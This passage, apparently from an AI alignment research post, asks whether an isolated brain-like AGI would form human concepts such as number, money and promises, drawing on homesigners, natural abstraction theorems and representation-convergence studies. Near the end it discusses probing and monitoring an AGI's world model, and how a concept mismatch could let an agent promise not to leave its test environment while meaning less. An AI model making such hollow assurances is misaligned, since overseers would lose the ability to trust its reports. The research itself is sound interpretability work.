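| Color categories with roughly English boundaries | 10% | 15% | 90% |
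| Human emotions, such as anger and disgust | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Phonemes | 1% | 10% | 95% with an alphabet, 40% with speech alone |
| Money | 1% | 35% | 95% |
| Promises | 2% | 50% | 95% |

An isolated agent could discover that it was wrong about where it left a tool, but it would have nobody else to attribute a mistake to. If its cameras worked like human eyes, it might divide warm colors from cool ones, but it would have little reason to put other color boundaries where English does. It might have a concept of being in danger, but without a human body or human company, it probably wouldn't group its states the way people group emotions.

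Agents that live together might not need money or promises if they are copies with the same goals, because one can ask another for help. Agents with different goals would have more reason to trade and make commitments. Agents of either kind would have no use for phonemes if they exchanged digital messages instead of sounds.

### The analogy with language-deprived people

A brain-like AGI might lack many of these concepts because it would learn much as people do, and people often fail to form them without help. Adult homesigners had trouble with exact numbers and with understanding false beliefs, and illiterate adults had trouble with phonemes, even though they all lived among people who had these concepts. An AGI that grew up alone would have even less to learn from.

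This argument is most convincing for phonemes and money, which depend on things an isolated agent would never encounter. It is weaker for false belief, because some of the people who failed may have had the concept but not thought to apply it. It is also weaker for exact number, because an AGI might have a much better memory and far more time.

An AGI built to track 40 objects at once, instead of the three or four that people can manage, could notice that one of its 40 tools was missing without having any concept of 40. This might delay the invention of counting, just as a shepherd who recognizes every sheep has less need to count the flock. The AGI would still need numbers to compare its tools with a series of days, or to keep track of sets too large for its memory. Its hardware would contain exact counters, but these would help only if its learning subsystem could use them, and it might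 be unable to, much as people can't read off how often their own neurons fire.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, an AGI could do a thousand years of thinking in ten years. The people who invented counting had nobody to teach them, so an AGI might invent it too. But plants and other physical things wouldn't develop any faster, so an AGI learning from the physical world would gain experience more slowly than thinking time. A simulated world could be sped up along with the AGI.

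People also develop such tools in communities that keep gaining new children, as the signers in Managua did. A group of AGIs could bring in new, untrained members in place of children, or its designers could keep the older members' learning flexible. An isolated agent would have to invent a counting system and remember it without anyone to correct its mistakes.

Social concepts might be harder for an AGI to learn than for a person. Byrnes thinks developers won't give AGIs human social instincts by default, because they would first have to find out how those instincts work and then choose to include them. A baby is drawn to faces and voices before she understands either. An agent without that drive might treat other agents like any other moving objects.

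An AGI raised outside human culture could still have practical reasons to learn about minds. If two agents compete for hidden batteries, the one that realizes its rival can be mistaken has an advantage. Byrnes argues that social instincts aren't essential for general intelligence, because some sociopaths can answer questions about honor and justice correctly without caring about either. This suggests that people can have these concepts without the usual motives. But those sociopaths grew up hearing others talk about honor, so their example doesn't show that anyone could develop the concept alone.

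### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect fewer gaps. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one part of the world usually affects distant parts only through a few summary properties. To predict how a hot gas will warm a room, for example, you need to know its temperature but not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis is that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

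Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them using different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition means that once you know Λ, you can't learn anything more about one part from the other. The second means you can work out Λ from either part alone. If X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two separate regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, temperature very nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it from either region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

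Suppose that Bob's variable also explains everything that connects the two regions. The temperature can be worked out from either region alone, so it is part of the information they share, and Bob's variable must determine it too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can be sure of a translation only if her concept can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, because Bob is allowed to use either one as his variable.

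The results still hold if the conditions are only nearly true. In one example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Both batches will usually have the same majority side, unless the coin is almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

However, Bob might be able to calculate the temperature from his variable without ever using the temperature to sort, remember or reason about anything. He would then have the information but not the concept. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they don't prove, is that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents directly, since these are the most compact summaries that suffice.

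The theorem helps explain why agents are more likely to share concepts of objects than of conventions. You can recognize an oak from its leaves or its bark, so two agents in the same forest could both find "oak" a useful summary. In a market where people pay with shells, many separate sales also provide evidence that shells are money, so money might be a natural latent for anyone who watches the market. But the theorem applies only if both agents make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, and an AGI that has never seen a market makes no predictions about one. A private promise is even harder to detect, because it may leave no evidence outside two people's memories until it comes due.

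Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. That is plausible for "dog", but children learn even the first few number words slowly. The speed of word learning is therefore better evidence for natural concepts of objects than of exact number.

The critique *Natural Abstractions* distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information explains which ones they learn. The first could be true even if the second is wrong, so it is worth checking directly whether different systems learn similar representations.

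### Do neural networks converge on the same representations?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that as vision models and language models grow, their measures of how similar things are to one another increasingly match. The researchers suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

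Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes. Similarity scores can rise simply because the networks are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by comparing the scores with those expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward overall similarity then largely disappeared. Larger networks still matched more closely in which items were nearest neighbors, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can make the overall trend disappear.

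Newer evidence suggests that networks also use their representations in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified, for each word or image category, the change in a network's internal activity that most increased its tendency to produce that word or category. A rotation that approximately matched these changes between two networks for some words also worked for words that hadn't been used to find it.

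Vision and language models may represent things similarly partly because they share a culture, since they usually learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others, so agreement about pictures of dogs is little evidence of agreement about promises. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest interpretation, that different models converge on the structure that produces their observations. If so, an AGI that never observed people would have no reason to converge on concepts that are needed only to explain people's behavior.

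A better test for brain-like AGI would compare world models that learn to predict the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) addresses this comparison and describes it as largely unexplored.

### Searching for "promise" in an AGI's world model

These uncertainties matter to anyone who wants to check an AGI's intentions by examining its world model. Suppose researchers look for the concept of a promise in an agent that grew up alone. They plan to show it 1,000 videos of people talking, half of which include a promise. They first have to switch off its learning, because a brain-like AGI would learn continually and the videos might otherwise teach it the concept.

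A linear probe of the agent's internal activity then identifies the promises 80% of the time. This doesn't yet show that the agent has the concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern has to carry information about that thing, the system has to use the information, and it must be possible for the system to get it wrong.

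The probe tests only the first condition, and it may be detecting a simple cue such as a handshake. To test the second, the researchers could remove the information the probe detects and see whether the agent gets worse at predicting who will turn up to help the next day. To test the third, they could record the agent's activity during a video that contains a promise and insert it while the agent watches a video without one. If the pattern represents promises, the agent should then expect the speaker to turn up.

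Even an agent that passed all three tests might have a concept with different boundaries, such as "a signal that someone will do something". The researchers could compare these cases:

| What happens | Did the signal predict the action? | Did anyone break a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbor promises to help and comes | Yes | No |
| A neighbor promises to help and doesn't come | No | Yes |
| A neighbor promises to help, is told not to bother and doesn't come | No | No |
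| A neighbor says he will probably be nearby and doesn't come | No | No |

If the agent treats the last three cases alike, it has a concept of reliable signals but not of promises. Researchers who labeled the pattern "promise" might trust the agent too much. For example, it could tell them that it won't leave its test environment and mean only that it doesn't currently expect to.

If the search finds nothing, the agent may still be able to learn the concept. Wentworth compares such cases to that of a person from a desert who has no concept of snow but would understand it after seeing some. Researchers could turn the agent's learning back on, show it a community whose members make promises, and count how many examples it needs.

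The agent may also have concepts that no human has. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to invent its own concepts as it learns. He thinks matching its world model to one that people can read would produce at best a fuzzy match, with each model containing some concepts that the other lacks. For example, an agent that can copy itself might have a concept for everything that happened before it and a particular copy separated, because they both remember those events and never need to tell each other about them. People can understand this concept even though they have no everyday use for it, but others might be much harder to explain.

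Byrnes suggests training a separate detector for each of 30,000 dictionary words and using them to monitor an AGI's thoughts. An AGI raised outside human culture might have no concept of a promise, but the "promise" detector would still give every thought a score. There would also be no detector for a concept that isn't in the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations of a network always depend partly on the concepts and assumptions of the person interpreting it. Researchers should therefore also start from the network, by finding patterns that strongly affect the agent's predictions and then investigating what triggers them.

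### Testing the predictions

Researchers could begin by testing the predictions on agents much simpler than an AGI. The tests should be short, or use a copy of the agent with its learning switched off, so that the agent doesn't learn the concept during the test.

| Concept | What the agent would do if it had the concept |
|---|---|
| Objects and categories | Search for something that rolled out of sight, and treat a new plant like similar ones |
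| Positions | Find something hidden to the left of a landmark after losing its bearings |
| Exact numbers | Collect one stone for each knock it hears, even when there are too many to remember individually |
| False beliefs | Expect another agent to look for a tool where it was before someone secretly moved it |
| Color categories | Mistake borderline colors for more typical greens or blues, more than its cameras can explain |
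| Human emotions | Group scenes of angry people together even when their faces and actions differ |
| Phonemes | Remove the first sound from made-up words |
| Money | Expect a token to stop buying things when others stop accepting it, although the token hasn't changed |
| Promises | Distinguish a broken promise from one that the other person canceled |

To test an isolated agent for the social concepts, researchers would first have to introduce it to other agents or show it recordings of people. An early failure would be weak evidence that the agent lacked the concepts, because it might not understand what it was seeing.

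The percentages mostly reflect uncertainty about how people would design the system. Ten copies of one agent might therefore all invent exact numbers or all fail to. Raising agents that differ in memory, speed and social drives would be more informative. For example, if isolated agents with small memories learned to count and those with large memories never did, that would support the idea that a good memory can delay the invention of number.
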